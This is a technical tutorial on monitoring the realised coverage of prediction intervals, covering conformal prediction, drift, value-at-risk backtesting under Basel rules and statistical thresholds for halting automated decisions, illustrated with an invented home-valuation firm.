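# Monitoring the realised coverage of prediction intervals and stopping automated decisions when it falls

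## Prediction intervals, their hit rate and the switch that depends on it

A prediction interval is a range that a forecaster issues before the outcome is known, together with the probability that the outcome will fall inside it. A bank can forecast an interval for tomorrow's trading loss, a health agency for next week's hospital cases, and a lender for the price a home would fetch. Many automated systems act on such intervals without human review, approving a loan or sending an offer if the range is narrow enough. These systems rely on a stated share of outcomes, say 90%, falling inside the intervals, but that figure can stop being accurate while the software keeps running unchanged. To guard against this, an operator compares the stated share with outcomes as they come in, and decides beforehand what the system must do if the two diverge.

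Banks need to know what the homes that secure their mortgages are worth. An appraiser's visit usually gives an accurate figure, but banks cannot regularly send appraisers to thousands of homes, as *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues, 2023) points out. Lenders therefore use automated valuation models, which estimate a price from a home's size, location and other recorded features. The models lack data on much of what buyers pay for, such as the floor plan or the state of the kitchen, so an estimate is of limited use without some idea of how wrong it may be.

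The example from here on is an invented firm that values 100 homes a week and attaches a 90% prediction interval to each valuation. The firm's software automatically makes the owner an offer if the interval is narrow, but a person reviews the valuation first if it is wide. Each week's batch leads to 40 sales, about nine weeks after the valuation, and the firm can then check whether each interval contained the sale price.

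### Coverage, misses and width

The 90% is the interval's stated coverage. Suppose the firm values a flat at $400,000, with an interval from $360,000 to $440,000. A sale at $431,000 is a hit, while one at $452,000 is a miss, which bank rules call an exception. Realised coverage is the share of known outcomes that fell inside their intervals. If 40 homes sell in a week and six are misses, realised coverage is 34/40, or 85%. One such week is only weak evidence that the true hit rate is below 90%. Even if the rate is exactly 90% and misses are independent, the firm will see six or more misses in about one out of every five weeks with 40 sales.

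Coverage is also easy to fake. An interval from zero to infinity always contains the price but is useless. A system could issue that interval for nine homes in ten and an interval of exactly one dollar for the tenth. Its realised coverage would match the stated 90% while giving no information about any home. The record therefore has to include interval width as well as misses. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data*, a 2026 evaluation of ten interval methods, sets the usual target of 90% coverage with the narrowest intervals that achieve it.

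Real sales data show a trade-off between coverage and narrow intervals. In *On the uncertainty of real estate price predictions*, Bastos and Paquette (2024) built intervals for 8,249 homes sold in San Francisco between 2020 and 2023. When they used their machine-learning model to produce 90% intervals directly, the median width was 45% of the sale price, and only 78% of prices fell inside. After a correction of the kind described next, coverage rose to 90% and the median width to 62%. A firm that made automatic offers when intervals were narrow would have preferred the uncorrected ones. In Oslo, Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues studied 26,362 apartment sales, and the narrowest intervals that still achieved 90% coverage had a median width of about 32% of the price.

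### Sizing an interval from past errors

That correction is conformal prediction, a way of sizing intervals from a model's own past errors. The most common version, split conformal prediction, gets its name from splitting the data in two. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out in four steps, here with the firm's homes filled in:

1. Fit the valuation model on one part of the past sales.
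2. Take the other part, say 99 sales that the model has never seen, and compute the error on each: the distance between the model's estimate and the sale price.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and pick out the 90th. Suppose it is $40,000.
4. For each new home, issue the model's estimate plus or minus $40,000.

This works because, if the new home is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, its still unknown error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of taking one of the lowest 90 places, in which case it is no bigger than $40,000. For n past errors and a permitted miss rate α, the rule is to pick the past error ranked (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The chance of a hit is then at least 1 − α and, if no two errors tie, at most 1/(n + 1) more than that.

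The argument does not require the valuation model to be accurate. A bad model has large past errors, so it gets intervals wide enough to contain the true value at the target rate. When very few past errors are available, the rule cannot produce a finite interval. For example, with eight errors and a 90% target, it requires the ninth smallest error, which does not exist, so the interval has to be infinite.

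The 90% hit rate is an average over all the batches of 99 past sales that the firm might have drawn, but the firm has only one batch. The long-run hit rate varies from batch to batch, following a beta distribution with a standard deviation of about three percentage points for 99 past errors and about one point for 999. A system with 99 calibration errors could therefore have a hit rate of 87% for as long as it keeps them, even if the market is stable and nobody has made a mistake.

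The four steps also give every home the same margin, so the firm can't sort homes by width as it wants to. The usual remedy is to divide each past error by an estimate of how hard that home was to value. Suppose the typical error is $15,000 for a flat in a large modern block and $50,000 for an old detached house, and the 90th smallest of the scaled errors is 2. Multiplying each typical error by 2 gives the flat a margin of plus or minus $30,000 and the house plus or minus $100,000. Bastos and Paquette used a related method. Their model estimates a low and a high price for each home, and the past errors determine how far to move both ends outward.

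### Exchangeability, and what drift does to it

The guarantee depends entirely on the condition "no different in kind", which is technically called exchangeability. A sequence is exchangeable if every ordering of it is equally probable, so that the order carries no information. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, and so are names drawn from a hat without putting them back, even though those draws are not independent. If the firm's pricing errors were exchangeable, someone who received them with the dates removed could only guess which came first.

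House prices rarely oblige for long. If the market turns, a model fitted to last year's sales will be too high on most homes; if the market becomes erratic, the errors spread out. In either case recent errors tend to be larger than old ones, the new error no longer has an equal chance at every rank, and the proof fails at its first step. *OmniST* (2026), a paper on forecasting across networks of sensors, puts the consequence bluntly: a margin frozen on an old batch of errors systematically covers too few of the later outcomes. (That is for errors that grow. If they shrink, the intervals become wider than they need to be, and the hit rate goes up.)

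*Adaptive conformal under distribution shift*, a tutorial for the Python library tsbootstrap, shows how far coverage can fall. One example uses the yearly flow of the Nile at Aswan, which dropped sharply around 1898. A 90% interval whose width was set using the 27 earlier years contained the flow in only 34% of the 73 years from 1898 on. This example is deliberately harsh, because the forecast stays fixed at the old average. In a simulated series whose level jumped and whose noise tripled, coverage fell from 91% before the break to 39% after it.

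Similarly large drops in coverage happen with less contrived data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, a 2026 study, tested five kidney-disease models with a 90% coverage target. The models output sets of possible diagnoses rather than numerical ranges, but the guarantee is the same. On held-out patients from the original data set, coverage ranged from 80% to 98%. On a demonstration sample of hospital records from another source, it was below 25% for all five models.

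It is hard to predict how much a given shift in the data will reduce coverage. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the same COVID-19 disruption and found that the loss of coverage ranged from negligible to catastrophic. Standard detectors of changed data flagged all eight tasks, so they could not distinguish the models that had failed from those that still worked. Lee proposes a check on the model before deployment, but it transferred only partly to other data sets. This is the strongest reason for an operator to monitor outcomes as well as inputs.

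The Oslo and San Francisco studies both split their sales at random, without regard to date, so a later sale could help set the width of the interval for an earlier one. Because random splitting makes the order of the sales uninformative, the 90% coverage in San Francisco is good evidence that the correction achieves the coverage the theorem guarantees, but much weaker evidence about coverage for next quarter's sales, which a firm has to price. Some drift can be removed beforehand. Bellotti (2017), in *Reliable region predictions for automated valuation models*, adjusted the older prices in his London data for the general trend, but a turn in the market is not predictable in the same way. Other methods adjust the intervals automatically as misses occur, but this makes them wider.

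### Coverage on average and coverage within a group

Even with perfect exchangeability, the promised coverage is an average over all homes. Suppose that 32 of the firm's 40 weekly sales are flats and eight are houses, and that the intervals hold for 95% of the flats and 70% of the houses. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, as promised, but the miss rate for houses is 30%, three times the advertised rate. If the mix shifts to half flats and half houses, overall coverage drops to 82.5%, even though the valuation of each type has not changed.

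The guarantee covers only the average across all cases. "I may make all my errors on one class if I want," Angelopoulos wrote in the comments under Jessica's *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, a blog post that had found the guarantee almost too good to be true. Coverage was less uneven for the San Francisco homes. Bastos and Paquette divided their test homes into thirds by floor area, and the 90% intervals held for 93% of the small homes, 92% of the medium-sized homes and 85% of the large ones.

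Without further assumptions about the data, the firm cannot guarantee 90% coverage for every single home. Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues cite a proof that only infinitely wide intervals would achieve this. The firm can instead run the four steps separately for each group, setting one margin from past errors on flats and another from past errors on houses. The guarantee then holds within each group, but each margin is based on fewer past errors. *Clustered Conformal Prediction for the Housing Market* (Hjort, Williams and Pensar, 2024) studied 286 Norwegian municipalities, of which 167 had fewer than 100 sales in the data. With a single national margin, coverage was off target in some municipalities, while local margins based on a handful of sales were erratic. Pooling municipalities with similar errors worked better than either, especially where sales were few.

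The invented firm makes automatic offers on homes with narrow intervals, so the coverage that matters is that group's. It isn't guaranteed to be 90%, even if coverage across all homes that sell is 90%. If a quarter of those homes had narrow intervals and only 78% of the narrow intervals contained the sale price, overall coverage would still be 90% if 94% of the other intervals did. An interval can be narrow because the home is easy to value or because the model underestimates its error, and the firm makes automatic offers in both cases.

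### Value-at-risk, an interval with one end

Some decisions need only one end of the interval. A mortgage lender worries that a home will sell for too little, so it needs only the lower bound. Banks apply the same idea to their trading portfolios and call it value-at-risk, or VaR. *Market risk terminology*, from the Basel Committee, which writes international bank rules, defines VaR as the worst expected loss over a given horizon at a chosen confidence level. "Worst" is a little misleading, because losses sometimes exceed the VaR. A bank that reports a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million is forecasting that it will lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred. As a prediction interval, this forecast has a lower bound of a $10 million loss, no upper bound and a stated coverage of 99%.

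*Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) treats VaR this way and adds time to the list of groups. A model that ignores the difference between calm and volatile markets can produce the right number of misses over a year (2.5 expected in 250 trading days) while its VaR estimates are too high in calm weeks and far too low in volatile ones. Such a model would pass a test that only counts misses. Bank supervisors nevertheless base penalties on that count. They have one great advantage over the home valuer, because each day's result is known by the next day.

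### The breaker

A breaker is a rule, fixed in advance, that restricts or stops automated decisions when the record of misses crosses a threshold. The name comes from the switch that cuts power to an overloaded circuit and from the trading halts that exchanges impose after a sharp fall in prices.

The breaker has four parts. The record lists every interval with its date and width and, once the outcome is known, whether the interval contained it. The test turns the record into a number, most simply a count of misses among the last 100 sales. The threshold is the value of that number at which the breaker trips. The fallback is what the system does after that. It may widen its intervals, send every case to a person, switch to a simpler model or make no decision. Firms often have a dashboard that provides the record and the test. Without a threshold and a fallback, people have to meet after a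 bad month to decide what to do, somebody will have a plausible reason to wait for more data, and the offers continue in the meantime.

Such a rule would respond late at the invented firm. With 40 sales a week, the firm should see about four misses a week at 90% coverage and about 12 at 70%, a difference that would be hard to overlook for long. But if coverage fell to 70% today, the first sales to reveal it would arrive in nine weeks, after the firm had issued 900 more valuations. About 360 of those homes would sell, with about 108 misses instead of the planned 36. The other 540 would not sell, so the firm would never learn whether their intervals were accurate.

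## Recording hits and misses

The invented firm waits about nine weeks to learn whether an interval contained the sale price. By then it may have replaced the model, and somebody may have corrected the data on the home. The firm therefore has to store each interval when it issues it, along with whatever else it will need to judge the result. For the flat valued at $400,000, the log entry might look like this:

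| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 March, 10:14 | Proof that the interval came before the sale |
| Interval | $360,000 to $440,000 | The test for a hit or a miss |
| Stated coverage | 90%, with 5% of prices expected on each side | The miss rate to compare with |
| Model version | Code, training data and the past errors behind the margin | Separate records for different models |
| Segment | Flat, city centre | A count for each type of home |
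| Action | Automatic offer | A count for the homes that no person reviewed |
| Exposure | $400,000 | More weight for expensive homes |

The firm can't skip this step and recompute the interval when the home sells. Suppose the flat sells for $452,000, a miss. In the meantime the firm has refitted its model on newer, higher prices, and the new version gives the same flat an interval of $385,000 to $465,000. The sale is a hit against that interval, but the firm based its offer on the old one. The new model's training data may even include this very sale. A record built this way shows how well the current model fits past prices, which is a much easier test than predicting prices before the homes sell.

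*Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (Li and Zhu, 2026) presents a method for comparing interval systems on live outcomes. The method formally requires that each case's interval, weight and segment depend only on information available at the moment of prediction. Segments can easily break this condition. If the firm created a segment afterwards for "homes that started a bidding war", it would fill the segment with homes that sold for more than expected, and coverage there would look very low under almost any model.

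The log is useful before the first home sells, because the firm can measure interval width without knowing the outcome. If a new model version halves the typical width, the firm can see the change the next morning.

### Which outcome counts

The firm also has to decide which price to compare with the interval. If the owner accepts the firm's offer of $400,000, that price is bound to fall inside the interval because the firm chose it. The firm can test the interval fairly only after an outside buyer pays for the flat. Even then, if the firm installs a new kitchen for $30,000 and resells the flat for $455,000, the price is above the interval but isn't clearly a miss, because the interval was for the flat with the old kitchen.

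Each evening, a bank calculates its VaR for the positions it holds, and the next morning its traders start changing them. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* therefore requires two measures of the day's result. Actual profit and loss is the change in value that the bank experienced, including the effect of trades made during the day. For hypothetical profit and loss, the bank revalues the previous evening's positions at today's prices, as if nobody had traded. Some of the literature, including *Virtual Historical Simulation for estimating the conditional VaR of large portfolios* (2019), calls the first measure "dirty" and the second "clean".

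The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives two reasons why actual results are a poor match for the VaR. Trading during the day tends to make results more volatile, so the loss can exceed the VaR even if the bank calculated the VaR correctly. Fee income arrives steadily and the VaR calculation usually leaves it out, so adding it to the day's result can hide a trading loss larger than the VaR. The rules exclude fees from both measures but keep trades made during the day in the actual result.

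For example, a bank might have a VaR of $10 million. On Monday, the previous evening's positions lose $8 million and the day's trading loses another $4 million. The actual loss of $12 million is a miss, but the hypothetical loss of $8 million is not. On Tuesday, the positions would have lost $11 million if left alone, but the traders sell early and the bank loses only $6 million. This is a hypothetical miss, which a supervisor looking only at actual results would not see.

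The Basel Committee has banks count the two kinds of miss separately over a year and use the larger number. A bank with four actual misses and six hypothetical ones has an official count of six, even if the misses fell on seven or more different days. Later penalties depend on this count. Both counts are useful because the hypothetical result is the cleaner test of the VaR calculation, while the actual result can reveal large risks that traders take during the day, even if the overnight VaR is accurate. Using the larger count somewhat raises the chance of a false alarm, since either count can be high through bad luck.

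The day on which a bank records a loss can also affect its count of misses. Banks adjust the value of some positions only once a month, for example to allow for the cost of selling them. A $6 million adjustment spread over 20 trading days would be $300,000 a day and would hardly ever cause a miss. The Basel Committee forbids this smoothing, so the whole $6 million goes into one day's actual result. The resulting miss may have little to do with that day's prices, but a bank that could spread its losses freely would have a good deal of control over its own count.

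### Missing outcomes

If a bank cannot produce the day's profit and loss, or the VaR to compare it with, the Basel Committee counts the day as a miss. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, considers it prudent to do the same once either figure is more than five business days late (ECB, 2026).

One way to handle missing outcomes is to drop them and calculate coverage from the rest. Suppose 40 of a firm's homes sell in a week, but a data supplier fails to deliver four of the prices, and three of the other 36 are misses. If the firm drops the four, realised coverage is 33/36, or 92%. If it counts them as misses, coverage is 33/40, or 82.5%. If it counts them as hits, coverage is 37/40, or 92.5%. The true figure lies between 82.5% and 92.5%, and an honest report would give both ends of that range.

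Dropping missing cases rewards an operator for losing the data on a bad day, or at least for recovering them slowly. If a missing figure counts as a miss, a bank can never improve its count by failing to calculate one, and it has a good reason to keep its systems working. However, the count then mixes computer faults with model errors. The rule also tempts the bank to fill gaps with plausible guesses, so the log should label every estimated outcome as an estimate.

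The rule can have a large effect on the count. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) uses ten sets of daily records that US banks gave the Federal Reserve on parts of their trading portfolios. Two of the ten had missing values, one on 0.9% of trading days and the other on 3.2%. At 3.2%, a bank would have gaps on eight days out of 250, while an accurate 99% VaR should produce 2.5 misses on average. Some of the reported records were also inconsistent. In a few, the bank placed a loss at the very top of its forecast range but reported a loss smaller than the VaR.

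A third option is to give the missing case a pessimistic value. In a test of risk measures for hedge funds, *The StressVaR* (2009) assumes that a fund lost 30% in the month it stopped reporting, and removes the fund from later months. This records the fund's disappearance as a loss, though the size of the loss is only an assumption.

Hits and misses can't be recorded this way for homes that never sell. If the firm counted the 60 unsold homes each week as misses, coverage would be 36% even with perfectly calibrated intervals.

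### Corrections after the fact

Some misses come from errors in the data, and it makes little sense to count them against the model. The ECB lets a bank withdraw a miss if the bank can document that a malfunction caused it, such as a computer error, a missing booking or the wrong set of positions. It does not accept as grounds that the loss was only slightly larger than the VaR or that the market moved unexpectedly. A bank also cannot withdraw a miss by repairing the model flaw that led to it, as "there is no backward adjustment". The repair only improves future intervals, and the bank was relying on the old one when the miss occurred.

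The firm should check its recorded hits for errors as readily as its misses. A wrong price can turn a miss into a hit as easily as a hit into a miss, but people seldom investigate hits. If the firm rechecks only its misses, corrections can only raise the measured coverage.

Sometimes it is unclear which data are right. On 6 May 2010, US share prices suddenly collapsed and some stocks traded at absurd prices, though many of these trades were later cancelled. *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* (2026), which forecasts how widely share prices move within a day, found that its main data source still had a low of $0.0001 for one stock, $0.14 for another and $2 for a third. A prediction interval for that day's price range could miss the range calculated from these figures but contain the one calculated from a second supplier's. The second supplier's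 data were also in doubt, because its prices for one of the stocks were on a visibly different scale. The study could not explain the difference because nobody had archived the information on how the supplier had adjusted its prices.

The firm can avoid most of this trouble by keeping the first recorded price and adding each revision with its date and source. It should also decide beforehand which version counts, perhaps the price on record 30 days after the sale. Otherwise somebody will have to choose between two prices while knowing which one would stop the automated decisions.

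### Misses above and below

The firm buys homes at about its own estimate and resells them. It benefits unexpectedly when a sale price is above the interval, but has paid far too much when the price is below it. About 5% of prices should fall on each side of a 90% interval, but realised coverage depends only on the total share that falls outside.

Suppose the firm values homes at $400,000, with 90% intervals from $360,000 to $440,000, but they sell for $380,000 on average. If sale prices follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $15,600, one home in ten sells for less than $360,000 and practically none for more than $440,000. Realised coverage is 90%, as stated, even though the firm is overpaying by an average of $20,000 a home. Over ten weeks and 400 sales, it records the 40 misses it expected. It has to count misses above and below the interval separately to see that all 40 were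 below, where it expected 20. The total matches because the intervals are too wide, which offsets the extra misses caused by centring them too high.

A shift in the centre usually raises total misses too, but by less than it raises the misses on one side. One method that Li and Zhu simulate has intervals of the right width for 95% coverage, but centred half a standard deviation too high. Under their assumptions, this raises the overall miss rate from 5% to 7.9%, while the rate of misses below the interval almost triples, from 2.5% to 7.2%. Counting only low misses would give a much clearer signal of this shift.

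The four-step conformal method from the previous section does not prevent this, because it uses only the distance between estimate and price, not the direction. The firm can keep the direction by subtracting the estimate from the sale price. It then sorts the 99 signed errors and uses the 5th and 95th as the ends of the margin. If the errors are exchangeable and there are no ties, the next price has a 5% chance of falling below the interval and a 5% chance of falling above it.

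### Size, exposure and segment

A home that sells for $355,000 and one that sells for $280,000 are both low misses for an interval that starts at $360,000, but the second falls short by $80,000 instead of $5,000. To compare misses of different sizes, the ECB uses the loss overshooting ratio:

(loss − VaR) / VaR

The ratio is the loss in excess of the VaR, divided by the VaR. With a VaR of $10 million, a loss of $12 million has a ratio of 0.2 and a loss of $30 million has a ratio of 2. For the hedge funds in *The StressVaR*, the average miss under the paper's proposed measure exceeded the VaR by about 40%, and the median miss by about 20%. An average excess twice the median suggests that a few misses were much larger than the rest, which a count of misses would not show.

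Exposure is the amount at stake in a decision. The previous section imagined a week with 32 flats and eight houses, in which the intervals held for 95% of the flats and 70% of the houses, or 90% overall. Now let each flat be worth $300,000 and each house $900,000. The flats are worth $9.6 million in total and the houses $7.2 million, so the miss rate weighted by value is:

(5% × 9.6 + 30% × 7.2) / 16.8 = 15.7%

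The firm is meeting its 10% target when every home counts equally, but is well over it when homes are weighted by value. The weight has to be the estimate from the log, because weighting by the eventual sale price would make a home count for less if it sold for too little. Weighting also makes the result noisier, since it depends more on the few expensive homes. In this example, 40 weighted sales give about as precise a result as 30 unweighted ones.

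Segment counts are needed because good results in one segment can offset bad results in another. If one trading desk loses $6 million against a VaR of $4 million while another gains $5 million, the bank loses only $1 million overall and records no miss. The Basel Committee therefore has banks test VaR at 99% for the whole bank and at both 97.5% and 99% for each desk that uses an internal model. The ECB expects banks to keep separate internal counts for any portfolio for which management has set a VaR limit.

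The home-buying firm most needs a separate count for its automatic offers and, within that group, a count of the low misses. Each further division leaves fewer outcomes in each group. Li and Zhu treat a segment with no outcomes as undecided, so their method cannot use that segment to reject a model, but it cannot certify the model either. A dashboard that shows such a segment in green because it has recorded no misses misleads the firm.

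## Setting thresholds on a fixed window of outcomes

The firm has to decide how many misses in a fixed window, such as the last 100 sales, are too many. By chance, a sound model will sometimes exceed this limit and a faulty one will sometimes stay below it, so the firm should work out how often each will happen before it sets the limit.

### The binomial test

Suppose each outcome has the same probability p of being a miss, and that one miss makes another neither more nor less likely. Any particular sequence of n outcomes with k misses then has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Multiplying by the number of such sequences gives the binomial formula:

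P(k misses) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

A bank with an accurate 99% VaR has p = 1%. Its chance of no misses in 250 trading days is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The chance of exactly one miss is 250 × 0.01 × 0.99^249, or 20.5%, because the miss can fall on any of the 250 days. The chances of two, three and four misses are 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These five figures add up to 89.2%, which leaves 10.8% for five or more misses.

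A supervisor who rejected every model with five or more misses would therefore reject 10.8% of the sound ones. Statisticians call such a false alarm a type 1 error. A missed failure, or type 2 error, happens when a faulty model stays below the cut-off. With p = 3%, the formula gives a 12.8% chance of four or fewer misses, so the same supervisor would accept 12.8% of the models with a true coverage of 97%. The Basel Committee publishes both error rates for a range of cut-offs, including these:

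| Reject at this many misses or more | False alarms (true coverage 99%) | Missed failures at 98% | At 97% | At 96% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 45.5% | 19.5% |

A true coverage of 97% is not close enough to 99%, as the original version of these rules, the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), explains. If trading results follow a bell curve, a loss level that covers 97% of days is 1.88 standard deviations from the average, and one that covers 99% is 2.33, so the faulty VaR is about a fifth too low. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, puts the shortfall at 27% for one distribution with more extreme gains and losses.

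### Three zones instead of one cut-off

Raising the cut-off from five to seven reduces false alarms to 1.4%, but then 37.5% of models with 97% coverage pass. Lowering it to three flags nearly all of those models, but also almost half of the sound ones. No cut-off makes both errors rare for every faulty model in the table, so the Basel Committee rejected a single threshold and uses two, which divide the possible counts into green, amber and red zones.

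The boundaries come from the cumulative probability, the chance that a sound model has a given number of misses or fewer. Amber begins at the first count where this reaches 95%. For 250 days that is five misses, where the cumulative probability is 95.88%, up from 89.22% at four. Red begins where it reaches 99.99%, at ten misses. A sound model leaves the green zone 10.8% of the time, not 5%, because the cumulative probability at five misses includes the chance of exactly five, which already puts the bank in amber. A sound model reaches red about three times in 10,000.

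In the amber zone, the supervisor should ask for more information about the model before acting. Higher counts within the zone are stronger evidence of a faulty model. Exactly five misses are only 1.6 times as likely with 97% coverage as with 99%, while exactly nine are more than 100 times as likely. The probability that a model is faulty also depends on how common faulty models are. If one model in ten had a true coverage of 97% and the rest had 99%, about 15% of the models with exactly five misses would be faulty, compared with about 62% of those with exactly seven.

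The home-buying firm can apply the same percentages to its last 100 sales. At its stated coverage of 90%, it should expect ten misses. Amber begins at 15, where the cumulative probability is 96.0%, and red at 23. With a sound model, the count would reach amber 7.3% of the time. If true coverage fell to 80%, the count would reach amber 92% of the time but red only 26%. A firm that waited for red to stop making offers would usually keep buying while its intervals missed twice as often as stated. The 99.99% boundary suits a supervisor who wants to be almost certain before presuming that a bank's model is at fault. The firm has less reason to wait for such strong evidence, because pausing its offers for a week would cost little.

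### How many outcomes it takes

The firm can also start from the fall in coverage it wants to detect and work out how many outcomes that requires. Let p₀ be the promised miss rate and p₁ the rate it wants to catch. In N outcomes, the observed miss rate varies around the true rate p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). To limit false alarms to 5%, the cut-off has to be 1.645 standard deviations above p₀. To catch the failure 80% of the time, it also has to be 0.842 standard deviations below p₁. (Statisticians call this 80% the power of the test.) Both distances have to fit into the gap between p₀ and p₁. Solving for N gives the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook:

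N = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

For a fall in coverage from 90% to 85%, p₀ is 0.10 and p₁ is 0.15:

N = [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05]² ≈ 252

At 40 sales a week, the firm would need a little over six weeks. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would take only about 69 outcomes, because N depends on the square of the gap. For a bank whose coverage falls from 99% to 98%, the formula gives about 793 outcomes, or more than three years of trading days. The formula allows fractional numbers of misses. NIST gives a correction that adds 1/(p₁ − p₀), which raises the firm's first figure to 272 outcomes and the bank's to 893.

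In a simulation in *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (Kratz, Lok and McNeil, 2016), evidence against a faulty model built up slowly. The model assumed a normal distribution, but extreme losses were more common than this distribution implies, so its 99% VaR should have been 12% higher. Counting misses at the 99% level detected the error 32% of the time after 250 outcomes and 67% of the time after 2,000, or eight years of trading. Counts at the 97.5% level were almost useless because the correct and incorrect VaR differed by less than 2% at that level.

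The bank can detect a faulty model more reliably from the same days of data by counting misses at several levels at once. Kratz and colleagues' eight-level test, starting at 97.5%, detected the faulty model 90% of the time after 2,000 outcomes. The false-alarm rate was about 5% for both tests. The home-buying firm could similarly log 80% and 95% intervals alongside its 90% one, but it might then reject a model for errors at a level it doesn't use in its decisions.

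### Kupiec's test

The cut-offs so far respond only to too many misses. Too few are also a fault, because they mean that the intervals are wider than promised. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test that checks for both. It compares how well two miss rates explain the record: the promised rate p and the observed rate p̂, which is the number of misses x divided by the number of outcomes n. The observed rate always fits at least as well, and the test measures how much better:

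LR = 2 × [x × ln(p̂/p) + (n − x) × ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))]

The likelihood ratio statistic, LR, is zero if the observed rate equals the nominal rate and grows as the difference between them increases. If the model is sound and n is large, LR exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so 3.84 is the usual critical value.

Suppose the firm records 35 misses in 250 sales at a stated coverage of 90%. The observed miss rate is 14%, and

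LR = 2 × [35 × ln(0.14/0.10) + 215 × ln(0.86/0.90)] = 2 × (11.78 − 9.77) ≈ 4.0

This is just above 3.84, so the test rejects the model. With 34 misses, LR would be 3.3 and the model would pass. The test also rejects a model with too few misses, in this case 16 or fewer. A firm concerned only about too many misses can use the binomial formula instead, which rejects the model at 34 misses with the same 5% limit on false alarms.

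The test is less reliable for a 99% VaR, where misses are rare. Campbell points out that the formula breaks down at zero misses, because it then requires the logarithm of zero, and a sound model has no misses in 8.1% of years. It also has low power. Campbell cites Kupiec's result that a year of data exposes a VaR with only 97% coverage about 65% of the time, and two years about 90%. (Campbell gives the cut-off for one year as eight misses, but the formula already rejects at seven, and the 65% fits seven.)

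### Misses that come in clusters

A count of misses doesn't show whether they were clustered. If a bank's losses exceed its 99% VaR on four consecutive days and no others that year, the bank stays in the green zone. Yet a model whose misses were independent and fell on 1% of days would produce such a run only about once in 400,000 years. Clusters usually mean that the model adjusts too slowly when markets become more volatile, and they are dangerous because they leave the bank little time to recover between losses.

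Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, proposed a framework that also tests for this. The simplest version asks whether a miss is more likely on the day after a miss than on the day after a hit. Take a system that issues one 90% interval a day and has 25 misses in 250 days, exactly as promised. The table sorts the days by what happened the day before:

| The day before | Misses | Hits | Miss rate |
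|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | 8 | 17 | 32% |
| Hit | 17 | 208 | 7.6% |

If misses were independent, both rates should be near 10%, with two or three misses following another miss instead of eight. The test statistic again compares two explanations of the record, one with a single miss rate of 10% and one with separate rates of 32% and 7.6%:

LR = 2 × [8 × ln(0.32/0.10) + 17 × ln(0.68/0.90) + 17 × ln(0.076/0.10) + 208 × ln(0.924/0.90)] ≈ 10.7

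The critical value is 3.84, as before, so the test clearly rejects independence. Kupiec's statistic for the same record is zero. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of the miss rate and the clustering, with a critical value of 5.99.

The combined test helps most with models that respond slowly. Lopez simulated a model that sets its VaR from the last 500 days of returns, weighted equally. In samples of 250 days, a test of the count alone detected the flaw 23% of the time and the combined test 33% of the time. A bank that already knows clustering is the likely problem does better to test for clustering alone. In an example from Campbell with the right number of misses but too many of them in clusters, the clustering test detected the fault 56% of the time and the combined test 50%.

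The simple version looks back only one day, so it may not detect a miss that makes another more likely a week later. Pajhede (2015), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, instead checks for a miss on any of the last several days. With 1,000 simulated days and a ten-day look-back, this roughly doubled the detection rate for a slow model like the one Lopez used. Pajhede also found that the textbook critical value can be far off when misses are rare. At a stated coverage of 99% and 500 outcomes, the original combined test rejected only 1.1% of sound models instead of the intended 5%, so it also let through more faulty ones than necessary. At 90% coverage it rejected 5.0%. When misses are rare, a bank should find the critical value by simulating sound models.

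*Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data* (Clements and Taylor, 2003) showed that Christoffersen's test is also unsuitable when volatility follows a repeating pattern, and illustrated the problem with intraday data on share-index futures.

### What correlation costs

The home-buying firm has a related problem within each week. Its 40 weekly sales take place in the same market, so if mortgage rates jump, many of them can miss together. With m outcomes and a correlation of ρ between the misses of any two, the variance of the weekly count is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. Dividing m by that factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outcomes that would carry the same information about the miss rate:

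40 / (1 + 39 × 0.05) = 40 / 2.95 ≈ 14

Even a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes in the same week removes about two-thirds of the firm's evidence. To detect a fall in coverage from 90% to 85%, the firm needs about 743 sales instead of 252, which takes 19 weeks instead of six. More sales in the same week would hardly help. A week with 400 sales would provide as much evidence as 19 independent outcomes, and no week can provide more than 1/ρ, which is 20 here. The firm learns more from additional weeks, provided that one week's misses don't depend on the previous week's.

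Ignoring the correlation also causes false alarms. Over ten weeks and 400 sales, the firm expects 40 misses. If the misses are independent, the standard deviation is six, and a sound model has about a 4% chance of producing 51 or more. With a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation rises to 10.3 and the chance to roughly 15%. The firm would have to raise the cut-off to about 58 to bring the chance back below 5%.

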